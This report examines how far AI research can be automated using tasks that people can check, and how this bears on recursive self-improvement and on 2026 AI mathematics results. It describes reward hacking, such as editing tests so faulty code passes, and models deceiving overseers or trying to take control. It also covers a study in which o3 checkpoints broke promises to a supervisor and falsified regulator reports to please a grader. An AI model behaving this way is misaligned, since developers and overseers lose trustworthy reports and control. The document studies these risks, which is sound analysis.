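# Automating AI research with tasks people can check, and what recursive self-improvement would require

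## How AI models are trained and what AI researchers do

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work of building and improving AI systems. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term only for work that makes systems more capable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes safety and security research. The broader definition fits this report's subject better because both kinds of research follow the same steps.

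Until recently, people did nearly all AI research. AI companies now hand a growing share of it to their own systems. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, these systems write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. How far this can go if companies train AI only on work that people can check depends on how a model learns and on what AI researchers spend their time doing. Whether the outcome would be a faster way for people to do research or a process that improves itself without them depends on the same two things.

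### How a model learns

A language model is a large network of simple arithmetic units. Its weights are the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the next, and training adjusts them automatically.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every fragment of a word). Training then adjusts the weights slightly to give more probability to the word that actually came next. For example, if the text is "water boils at a hundred" and the model gives the next word, "degrees", a probability of 0.2, its error is about 1.6 on the usual measure, the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If new weights raise the probability to 0.6, the error falls to about 0.5. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the number of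 examples is in the billions or trillions. A run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal and continues text fluently but has not been trained to do what a user asks. Developers add that training in a stage called post-training. In one method, people write good answers and developers train the model to imitate them. In another, the model learns from human judgments. For example, it might write two letters declining an invitation, one curt and one courteous, and a rater might prefer the courteous one. Developers collect many such choices, usually train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as a score. This second method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts it toward the attempts that score well.

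Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with a program. For example, a model might write sixteen attempts at 17 × 23, and the program compares each final answer with 391. If five match, the update makes the steps in those five more probable and the steps in the other eleven less probable. For code, the program runs a set of tests, and for a formal proof, it runs a proof checker. Scoring is quick, takes few resources, and requires a way to recognise a good solution but no example of one. However, if the program checks only the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same score as sound reasoning.

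Training models on their own attempts, and on whether those attempts succeed, has become more important because older sources of training data are running short. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite a projection that the stock of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. They also note that people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for a system better than they are. Models have learned from their own attempts in mathematics and coding, but it is unclear how widely this works in other fields.

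### From a model to an agent

An agent is a model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. It reads the current state, takes an action, reads the result and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. The harness, which some writers call scaffolding, is the program around the model that makes this possible. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts the standing instructions, tool definitions, memory, stored skills and stopping rules as parts of the harness.

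An AI agent can be improved by changing its weights or its harness. Changing the weights takes a training run and produces a very long list of numbers that no one can read as an explanation, while changing the harness can mean editing a text file. With a better harness, an agent with the same weights may finish a task it failed before, for example because it now keeps notes or runs the tests before it stops. Both people and the agent can inspect the harness line by line, and an agent with permission to edit files can rewrite its own, which is why Chen and colleagues call this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

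### The jobs in AI research

Researchers divide the work in various ways. Chan, Padarath and colleagues list four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work into engineering and research. A finer division is more useful for asking what AI can take over, because tasks within the same project differ greatly in how soon anyone can tell whether they were done well. The times below are rough. A held-out test uses material that played no part in training or selecting the model.

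| Job | What a good result looks like | How soon it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | The answer changes what people build or study next | Months to years |
| Designing experiments | The outcome would differ depending on whether the idea is right, at a cost the team can bear | When the results arrive, or only later at a larger scale |
| Writing code | The code passes its tests, and other engineers can build on it | Minutes for the tests, months for the rest |
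| Running and debugging training | The run finishes without faults and the model improves as expected | Minutes to hours for a repair, months for the largest runs |
| Making data and tests | Models trained on the data do better on a held-out test; scores on a new test agree with performance in real use | Days to weeks for data, often after release for tests |
| Reading results | The conclusion survives when someone repeats or extends the experiment | Days to months, and sometimes never |
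| Deciding what enters the next model | The finished model is better overall and has no serious new faults | Months, after training and use |

Coding work is the quickest to check. SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, and the model succeeds if its change fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. Debugging can be nearly as easy to check. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days. The jobs then ran without crashing, so people could tell the work had succeeded without having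 to decide what makes research good.

But much of the job has no such moment. Someone watching a large training run has to decide whether an odd curve is noise or the start of a failure, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe this work as relying on rules of thumb and improvised interventions. A wrong decision may waste weeks, and the largest runs can last three months or more.

AI researchers test ideas on small models because small models are cheap to train, but they want to know how those ideas would affect large ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that cheap experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales, though researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. A small experiment can therefore give a clear result within hours, but the team may still have to pay for a large run to learn whether the idea works at that scale.

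The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which AI systems often do well on tests before release but less well in real conditions. A person who writes a new test can see at once that it runs and produces scores, but it takes longer to find out whether those scores reflect how a model performs in real conditions.

Reading results falls between the quick jobs and the slow ones. In CORE-Bench, a test that Anthropic cites, a model receives a paper's data and code, repeats the analysis and checks whether it obtains the published results, which a program can score. A match shows that the results can be reproduced, but not that they support the paper's conclusions.

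Choosing questions is the slowest to judge. Researchers use the word "taste" for skill at picking questions and experiments before the results are in. Anthropic also includes knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Some of this can be tested quickly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Such prediction is part of taste, but someone had already supplied the two ideas and the benchmark. Deciding what goes into the next model is difficult because a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. A company can rarely build it twice, with and without a change, to see which version is better.

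*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and agentic search, rates how independently AI works in each job. At level 2, AI carries out procedures people have specified, and at level 4 it works independently toward goals people have set. The team put running and monitoring experiments at level 4, along with deployment engineering, and put designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms at level 2. Seven other tasks fell in between. The ratings are one team's consensus opinion of its own work, and they can't separate quick feedback from other reasons a job might be easy to hand over. But the order is what one would expect if AI first takes over the jobs where good results show soonest.

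### What it means for people to be able to check

A human-supervisable task is one that a competent person, given reasonable time and tools, could either demonstrate or judge, directly or through a test the person wrote. Demonstrations are used for imitation, and judgments or tests supply the scores in reinforcement learning. A person who can judge a result need not be able to produce it; many mathematicians can follow a proof they would never have found. "Competent" means competent in the field. The boundary depends somewhat on the tools, because a reviewer with good software can judge more than one without it. A result that rests on mathematics no human has yet understood would fall outside the definition, at least until someone worked through it or a trusted proof checker passed it.

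The definition concerns what a person could do. What people actually do varies, and three arrangements are worth keeping apart.

In some work a person checks each result, as when an engineer reads every change an agent proposes and accepts it or sends it back. This is the closest form of supervision and the first to become impractical, because agents can produce changes faster than anyone can read them. If they do, Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development.

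In other cases, a person writes a test that checks the results. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border leveraged buyout, the purchase of a foreign company largely with borrowed money. A data company hires a specialist, who sets up a simulated office with documents and spreadsheets, writes the task and defines success. AI companies buy thousands of these environments and run their agents through them. The training software applies the specialist's criteria repeatedly, including any mistakes in them. Agents may also engage in reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure, such as by altering a test so that faulty code passes. The risk is greater when a model supplies its own scores, and Chen and colleagues found that training loops of this kind end up exploiting their own judges.

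Some work is human-supervisable, meaning that a person could check it, but in practice nobody does. An agent's log, for example, may be legible and go unread. Chan, Padarath and colleagues distinguish the capacity for oversight, meaning the expertise, staff and tools to do it, from the oversight that an organisation achieves, and they name cost and negligence among the reasons why an organisation may achieve less than it has the capacity for. If a company says only that people can review what its agents do, readers still don't know how often anyone does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, accordingly reports the share of research that AI performs and the oversight of its agents as separate measurements.

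### Three stages of automation

In assisted research, people do the research and AI systems help with parts of it. In largely automated research, AI systems do most of the work, including whole projects, while people set the goals and decide which results to act on. In recursive self-improvement, which has several competing definitions, an AI system improves itself, and the improved version is better at making further improvements.

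Responding to Anthropic's September figures, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that handing tasks to AI is different from automating them, that automating tasks is different from automating the whole research process, and that neither amounts to faster progress or recursive self-improvement. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task. He thinks people will still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to formalise but essential to the research.

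## The argument for training AI researchers only on work people can check

AI could take over more than Narayanan expects if companies can train it to do most AI research by scoring only results that a person could judge. The argument that they can has four steps.

1. People do every job in AI research today, and they judge one another's work well enough for the field to progress.
2. For each job there is therefore, in principle, a human-supervisable training task.
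3. A model trained on enough of these tasks, in enough variety, will be able to do the jobs about as well as capable researchers.
4. A company could then run many copies of the model and hand them most of its research, and nobody would have to judge superhuman work.

Step 1 is an observation that few people would dispute, although some of the judgments take years. Step 2 follows almost by definition, but only "in principle", because whether a company can afford enough of the tasks is an empirical question. Step 3 is also empirical, and most of the disagreement is about it. Step 4 follows if the jobs together make up the research, which Narayanan denies. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler, contains a possible answer, because it treats coordinating the tools as one more task. If people do that job and can tell when someone does it badly, a company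 can train for it as well.

The model that comes out of this research may still be far better than people at many things. A weak chess player can tell which of two chess programs is stronger by having them play a thousand games. Similarly, a researcher can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error on held-out text without understanding everything the model does. The gain over human research would come from AI researchers working faster and in greater numbers. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point about alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. He argues that AI at the level of top human experts would do at least as well as people working without AI, and much faster.

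None of this amounts to recursive self-improvement, because people still write the tasks and the tests. Once models do work that people can't judge, training needs another source of reliable scores, and the argument doesn't provide one.

### Where the argument comes from

The task-by-task view of AI research owes much to Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, define research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". He argued that AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and that none of them needs a system that can do everything. He reasoned that if AI can take over any given set of human tasks, it can take over those of AI research, and in the limit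 all of them. Drexler was responding to an older view that dates back to the 1960s, when I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers mostly imagined a single agent rewriting itself.

In Drexler's model, the systems that build AI stay separate from the systems they build. A translation program doesn't need to contain the systems that trained it, and each version can be fixed software that people test before release. Researchers wouldn't need a self-modifying agent to do AI research, though they might one day produce one.

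Drexler also thinks people could stay in charge without slowing the research down. He distinguishes three roles. Participation means acting inside the research loop, which may delay it. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, and monitoring means watching for danger in order to step in. He thinks guidance and monitoring can happen outside the loop. This seems too optimistic about guidance, because if the next experiment depends on someone's assessment of the last one, the research has to wait for that assessment.

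Drexler calls the whole process recursive technology improvement, and his later essay describes it as already under way, with people still directing the tools. Most of that is what this report calls assisted research. But if AI took over every task, including the guidance, the whole process could improve itself even if no single agent did. Drexler's distinction between the process and a single agent doesn't settle whether people would still set the pace.

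Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes how a company might train models for so many jobs, using a method Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks. In her example, an imaginary company first trains a model to predict text and video, then to imitate people using a computer, and then by reinforcement learning on a wide range of work. The model earns rewards for solving hard mathematics puzzles and for writing software that runs efficiently, has few bugs and satisfies human reviewers. For business advice, the reward depends on both how sensible the advice sounds and how well it works when people follow it. People don't have to score everything by hand, because they can use an automatic measure where they trust it, as a manager relies on sales figures.

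Cotra expects broad ability from this training because of its variety. A model can get good at predicting one narrow kind of text by memorising it (her example is New York Times wedding announcements). Memorising doesn't work for a great many kinds at once, so training pushes the model toward general principles, which also help in unfamiliar situations. This is a reason to expect step 3 to hold, but doesn't demonstrate it. Cotra assumes, without defending the claim, that the method scales up to models that can do scientific research. In one of the fullest accounts of how to train an AI researcher on human feedback, she makes this assumption to warn that a company racing ahead with only basic precautions would probably end up with models that try to take control from people.

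Some work is too large for one person to judge. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), by Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes a way to train models on such work if people can split it into smaller parts. Suppose the job is to defend a large computer network. People first demonstrate very small tasks, such as deciding whether one line of a log file looks suspicious, and the model learns to do them. A person then takes a slightly larger task, breaks it into small ones, has the model do them and combines the answers. The combined answers become training data, from which the model learns to do the larger task in one go. The cycle repeats with larger tasks until the model can handle jobs that nobody could have scored at the start.

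The method assumes that a person who can't judge a whole task can still identify its parts and do the smallest ones. The 2018 experiments didn't test either assumption with people. They used five toy problems, with a program in place of the person. One problem was to find the shortest path between two points, given only a way of combining two paths into a longer one. The models did about as well as models trained directly on the right answers, so the training loop can work on problems that are known to split neatly. Much research may not split so neatly. Carlsmith doubts, for instance, that a huge team of average online gig workers could assess new work in string theory, however finely someone divided the task.

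The four-step argument does not need amplification at first, because people already judge research on the scale that people carry out. Amplification would matter for research programmes too big for anyone to follow, and for keeping up with models after they pass human level.

### A project split into tasks

Suppose a team wants to reach the same model quality with 10% less computing by changing the mix of training data and the schedule that sets how fast the weights change. In this invented example, the costs and delays are rough guesses for a large AI company.

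| Task | Check | Cost of one check | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find earlier attempts | A specialist looks for missing or misreported results | An hour or two of the specialist's time | Same day |
| Propose twenty changes and rank them | Try all twenty on a small model and compare the results with the ranking | Twenty small training runs | Days |
| Write the code | The tests pass, and with the change switched off the new code reproduces the old results | A few minutes on one chip | Minutes |
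| Design the comparison | A second researcher looks for unfairness, such as tuning the new recipe more carefully than the old one | An hour's reading | Same day |
| Run it and repair crashes | The runs finish and record their error on held-out text | Little beyond the runs themselves | Hours to days |
| Decide whether a gain is real | Repeat the runs from different random starting weights | Two or three times the cost of the original runs | Days |
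| Predict the gain at a larger scale | Train a model ten times larger, with and without the change | Two medium-sized runs | Weeks |
| Decide whether to adopt the change | Train the full-size model and see how it performs in use | One very large run, and seldom a second for comparison | Months |

Every task has a check, as step 2 requires, but some checks can supply far more scores than others. If a code check takes five minutes and the company runs a thousand at a time, it gets 288,000 scores a day. If it trains four full-size models a year, it gets four scores a year for the decision to adopt a change.

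The early checks can also mislead, because gains at small scale may vanish at full scale. The model in training can then receive several good scores for work that produces no improvement in the end.

### Slow and rare feedback on large projects

Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts, and large projects finish too rarely to supply them. Carlsmith gives the example of business strategies. People can judge a strategy clearly enough by whether it made money, but the results come late and there are few of them to learn from. A two-year research programme has the same problem.

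A company can score the parts of a project instead, as in the table, but good parts can add up to a poor project if the question wasn't worth asking. The company can also have experienced researchers judge a plan before anyone carries it out. This takes an hour instead of two years, but their opinion is only a forecast of how the project will turn out. Cotra's scheme for business advice uses both the early opinion and the eventual result, which seems sensible for research too.

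Old projects are another source of scores. A company can show a model the small-scale results from a project that finished years ago, ask whether the change held up at full scale, and check the answer against what happened. Carlsmith suggests testing forecasting in a similar way, by keeping certain past events out of a model's training and seeing whether it can predict them. However, archives are biased toward the ideas that people chose to pursue and contain little about the ones they turned down.

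Companies might also avoid scoring the slow jobs at all by training models wherever good measures exist, until their general ability carries over to work that lacks such measures. Carlsmith thinks automation may well happen this way, but worries that it would take considerably more powerful models, which would be more likely to deceive the people in charge of them. This approach would also depend almost entirely on step 3, because models would have learned to do the jobs with the slowest feedback mainly by training on other work.

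### Research taste and work without a metric

A good researcher knows which experiment to run next, often without being able to explain why. If people can't write down what makes one choice better than another, it isn't obvious what a training program should score.

How serious this is depends on the kind of research, which Carlsmith sorts by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, the main question is whether a metric improved, such as a model's error in predicting internet text. In what he calls normal science, people ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was interesting, whether the explanation fits the data, and what to try next. He argues that people have a good record of answering these because experiments keep correcting them or they can check the reasoning formally. He puts mathematics in this group, which is why the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 matter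 as evidence for step 3. In conceptual research, people have neither experiments nor formal checks when they need to judge the work, so they can only think about it and argue. His main examples are philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where experts disagree for a very long time.

Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check it, not by how much insight it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but people could test its predictions, so Carlsmith doesn't class it as conceptual research.

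By this standard, a good deal of taste in AI research can be scored. A researcher who picks three ideas out of twenty is predicting that those three will do best, and small training runs can show whether the prediction was right. Training on such predictions requires running enough of the rejected ideas too, which takes computing time, but it doesn't require anyone to define good taste. Coming up with a new question and seeing that it matters is harder to turn into a prediction, and agents have so far done poorly on open questions of this sort.

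A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that work on making AI more capable has plenty of metrics, and that a company can eventually see whether its products sell. The reader adds that alignment has no such outside measure and depends on human judgment that may be wrong. Parts of alignment research do have metrics, such as how often a model cheats on its tests, and a lot of it is ordinary experimental science. But deciding which dangers to plan for, or whether the evidence is enough to call a system safe, is partly conceptual.

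Carlsmith wants to automate the experimental part first and use it to improve how people judge the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether an AI helps people find the ones they had missed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), are more pessimistic about this kind of gradual automation. They argue that alignment research contains many "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", and that even agents with no intention of sabotage could produce a safety assessment that is convincing but catastrophically wrong. A company might then release a dangerous system by mistake.

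The four steps are therefore most plausible for research that makes models more capable, and least plausible for deciding whether the resulting models are safe to use. A company could automate most of its research and still depend on people for the judgments where an error would do the most harm.

### People reward what looks right

A model can score well without doing good work by reward hacking or by flattering the judge's opinions. Cotra expects more trouble from a model that understands how its developers train it. Because people make systematic errors, such a model could sometimes score higher by deceiving them, and training would push it to do that.

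People have the same temptations, but colleagues usually know something about each other. Carlsmith imagines a manager whose code reviews would catch an innocent bug but miss one that an employee hid on purpose. The reviews are good enough as long as the manager has reason to think the employee isn't hiding anything, but there may be no such reason with an AI model. Step 2 leaves out the possibility that a check that works between colleagues is too weak for a model trained to pass it.

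In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether training makes models follow their grader, the automatic process that scores their work. A model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers told the two apart by changing what the models believed.

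They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, about an invented world in which the grader prefers one thing and some other party prefers the opposite. In one version, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The documents needed a second party because, in early trials with only one party's preference, the models generalised it to everyone else.

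The score compares how often the two copies use the feature. If *p* is the rate when the grader favours it and the other party doesn't, and *q* is the rate when the preferences are reversed, the score is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)).

A positive score means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. It did worst with a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four tests.

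They then measured four checkpoints, copies saved at different points during one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. Averaged over fourteen coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. Little changed when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, which counts against the possibility that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better.

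Another experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep its word or complete the job. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing and leaders who want honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the job finished, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%, respectively. On the scale above, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.75 to about 4.2. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

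The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing did not make an honest model dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, but a model that is honest for that reason may stop being honest when it thinks nobody is grading.

Drexler wrote in 2019 that rewards shape what a model learns but play no part in how it performs afterwards. The o3 results make that look too simple, because the late checkpoint acted on what it took to be the grader's preferences even in tests that gave it no reward. But the evidence comes from only one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues note that long projects such as automated AI research are quite different. They also had to retrain each checkpoint to measure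 it, which could have had other effects.

One reply to the objection is to make the checks harder to cheat. The study gives some support for this, because models that had learned to cheat in training followed the grader more. After OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b learned in training to pass tests by editing them, its average shift toward the grader on one style test rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15. Better checks should therefore help, but they can't remove the problem, because a model that tries to please the grader and a well-intentioned one get the same score on a perfectly fair test.

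Another reply is that research can tolerate much of this. If a model oversells a training recipe, the next run will probably disappoint. The team loses time and computing power but, as Carlsmith says, can try again. He contrasts this with a flaw in the case for a system's safety, where there may not be a second chance. A model that follows its grader might therefore still be a productive researcher on problems with a metric, but its account of its own failures would need separate checking.

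### From short tasks to long ones

Most of the easy checks are for short tasks, and skill at these may not carry over to long projects. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right will finish about 37% of such projects, and one that gets 99.9% right will finish about 90%. The two models would be hard to tell apart on a one-step task. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes would do better than these figures suggest. But noticing that an assumption made days earlier was wrong is a separate skill, and ten-minute tasks give no practice in it.

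However, people can supervise long tasks too. A thesis committee judges several years of work after some days of reading and a few hours of questions. Training can therefore include a few long projects, though each takes far more resources, and rely on short tasks for the rest. Cotra's reasoning about variety offers some hope that a few long projects would help a lot, but it concerns kinds of task and may not hold for length.

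Companies can test that directly. In Carlsmith's example, physics problems have three levels of difficulty, and people can evaluate only the first two. They train a model on the first level and test it on the second, which gives them some idea of how it will do on the third. He adds that this fails if the model is deliberately misleading the people who test it. Companies could apply the same method to length by training a model on tasks of up to a day and testing it on tasks that take a week. Good results would be only a weak reason to trust the model with a project that takes months, because a longer project may call for decisions that seldom come up in a week, such as whether to abandon the original question.

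## Mathematics in 2026 as a test of training on checkable problems

The idea that training on enough checkable tasks produces a capable researcher is most likely to hold in mathematics, because a computer can check every line of a finished proof. In 2025, AI systems could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In 2026, they solved problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

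### How a proof becomes a score

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Its library, Mathlib, holds a large body of mathematics that Lean has already checked. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), recent AI has made it possible for mathematicians to check their own papers in Lean.

Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Mathlib defines a number as even if it equals *r* + *r* for some *r*. Given that the two numbers are *a* + *a* and *b* + *b*, the model must find an *r* that works for their sum. Lean accepts the proof if the model gives *a* + *b* and shows that doubling it produces the sum, but reports an error if the model gives *a*. The training software scores an accepted proof as 1 and an error as 0. Lean checks every step, so a correct guess without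 a valid proof also scores 0.

A model can't learn from a problem if every attempt scores 0, so it needs problems it can sometimes solve. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes an early system built on this principle. Whenever the system found a new proof, its developers added it to the training data, and the retrained system could then solve somewhat harder problems. It eventually solved two problems adapted from the Olympiad.

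Lean only guarantees that a proof establishes the statement as someone wrote it in code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem: for positive whole numbers, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. The post's two-line Lean version looks right but allows zero, which makes it false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would only waste a training problem, because nobody can prove a false statement. A worse mistake is to add a condition that no number meets, because the statement then becomes trivially true and a model gets full marks for proving nothing of interest.

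So a person still has to read the statement but not the proof, which can save a great deal of work. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page proof whose Lean statement takes nine lines. But some statements are long. In October the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them.

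### What the models proved

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points can lie exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. The computing for all ten results would have cost a customer about $2,000, according to a company statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

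In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Over 88 hours, 10,000 agents used 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In *Noam Brown*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimated that one person working full time would need 4,000 years to think that much. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit and says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied part of the idea.

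OpenAI then published 722 papers at once in October. It had given its model about 4,000 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the results fell into 372 groups, one for each problem on which the model made progress. That is about 9% of the problems it was given. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

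*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, the full cost per result was about eleven times higher.

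The 199-page proof, one of these results, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, which was still open at the time, puts all the zeros that matter at a real part of 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, where earlier work had excluded only a thin region near 1. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this proof, so it probably cost far more than the average.

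About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry about companies formalising mathematics carelessly, but they write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems".

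It is less clear how much of this success came from training with a proof checker. OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the company trained the model, and in August the model translated its arguments into Lean only after finding them. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) attributes several recent gains in mathematics and coding to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which can score final answers as well as proofs. The results are what one would expect if training on checkable problems works, but nobody has published a comparison with a model trained some other way.

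### Patel's argument

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research will go the same way as mathematics. His reasoning has roughly six steps.

1. AI went from barely solving school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.
2. It did this on well-defined problems with reliable checks, without showing much ability to ask deep new questions.
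3. AI research has many problems of this kind, because researchers can measure whether a new recipe makes training more efficient.
4. Such problems matter more in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies want recipes that work and have needed little new theory.
5. Important advances in AI have come from combining ideas that were already around, which current models do well.
6. AI will therefore match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. The research it then does will lead to AI that is at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

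Patel also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up AI companies' work, including an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR.

On step 2, Patel answers the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, but he accepts that progress has favoured the parts of mathematics that are easiest to check, such as finding counterexamples. He may be conceding too much, since Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results.

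Step 4 is Patel's best point. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for the October results and expects uses to come once mathematicians understand the ideas. A proof that nobody understands is therefore worth much less than one people can build on, but a company can save money with a training recipe that nobody understands.

Patel's example for step 5 is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers published it in 2017, and many of them had already seen the promise of attention, a way to pass information across long sequences. Patel thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, a view that draws on his conversations with the AI researcher Sholto Douglas. This is easier to say in hindsight, because the right ideas were available alongside many that led nowhere. A fairer test would be to train a model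 only on text from before 2015 and see whether it invents the transformer.

### How AI research differs from mathematics

Patel has paid for some AI research himself. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, of why pretraining has improved since 2019. The study used somewhere between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 of computing. At Leech and colleagues' rates, $100,000 would buy between 100 and 1,000 average October results, or about a tenth as many if the cost of failures is included.

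| | Mathematics | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | Very roughly $100 to $1,000 for an average October result | A few minutes on one chip for a code change, up to $100,000 for a study like Han's, hundreds of millions for a leading model |
| Wait for the check | Usually minutes to hours, once the proof is in Lean | Minutes for code, days for small training runs, months for the largest |
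| Certainty of the check | Almost complete, if the statement is right | Statistical, and a gain on small models may vanish on large ones |
| Who picks the question | People, mostly from lists of known open problems | People set the goal and the metric, and agents can propose changes that might improve it |

Some checks in mathematics are slow too. Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, covers the idea that a conceptual breakthrough may take a century to prove valuable. The October problems avoided this delay because mathematicians had already decided they were worth solving.

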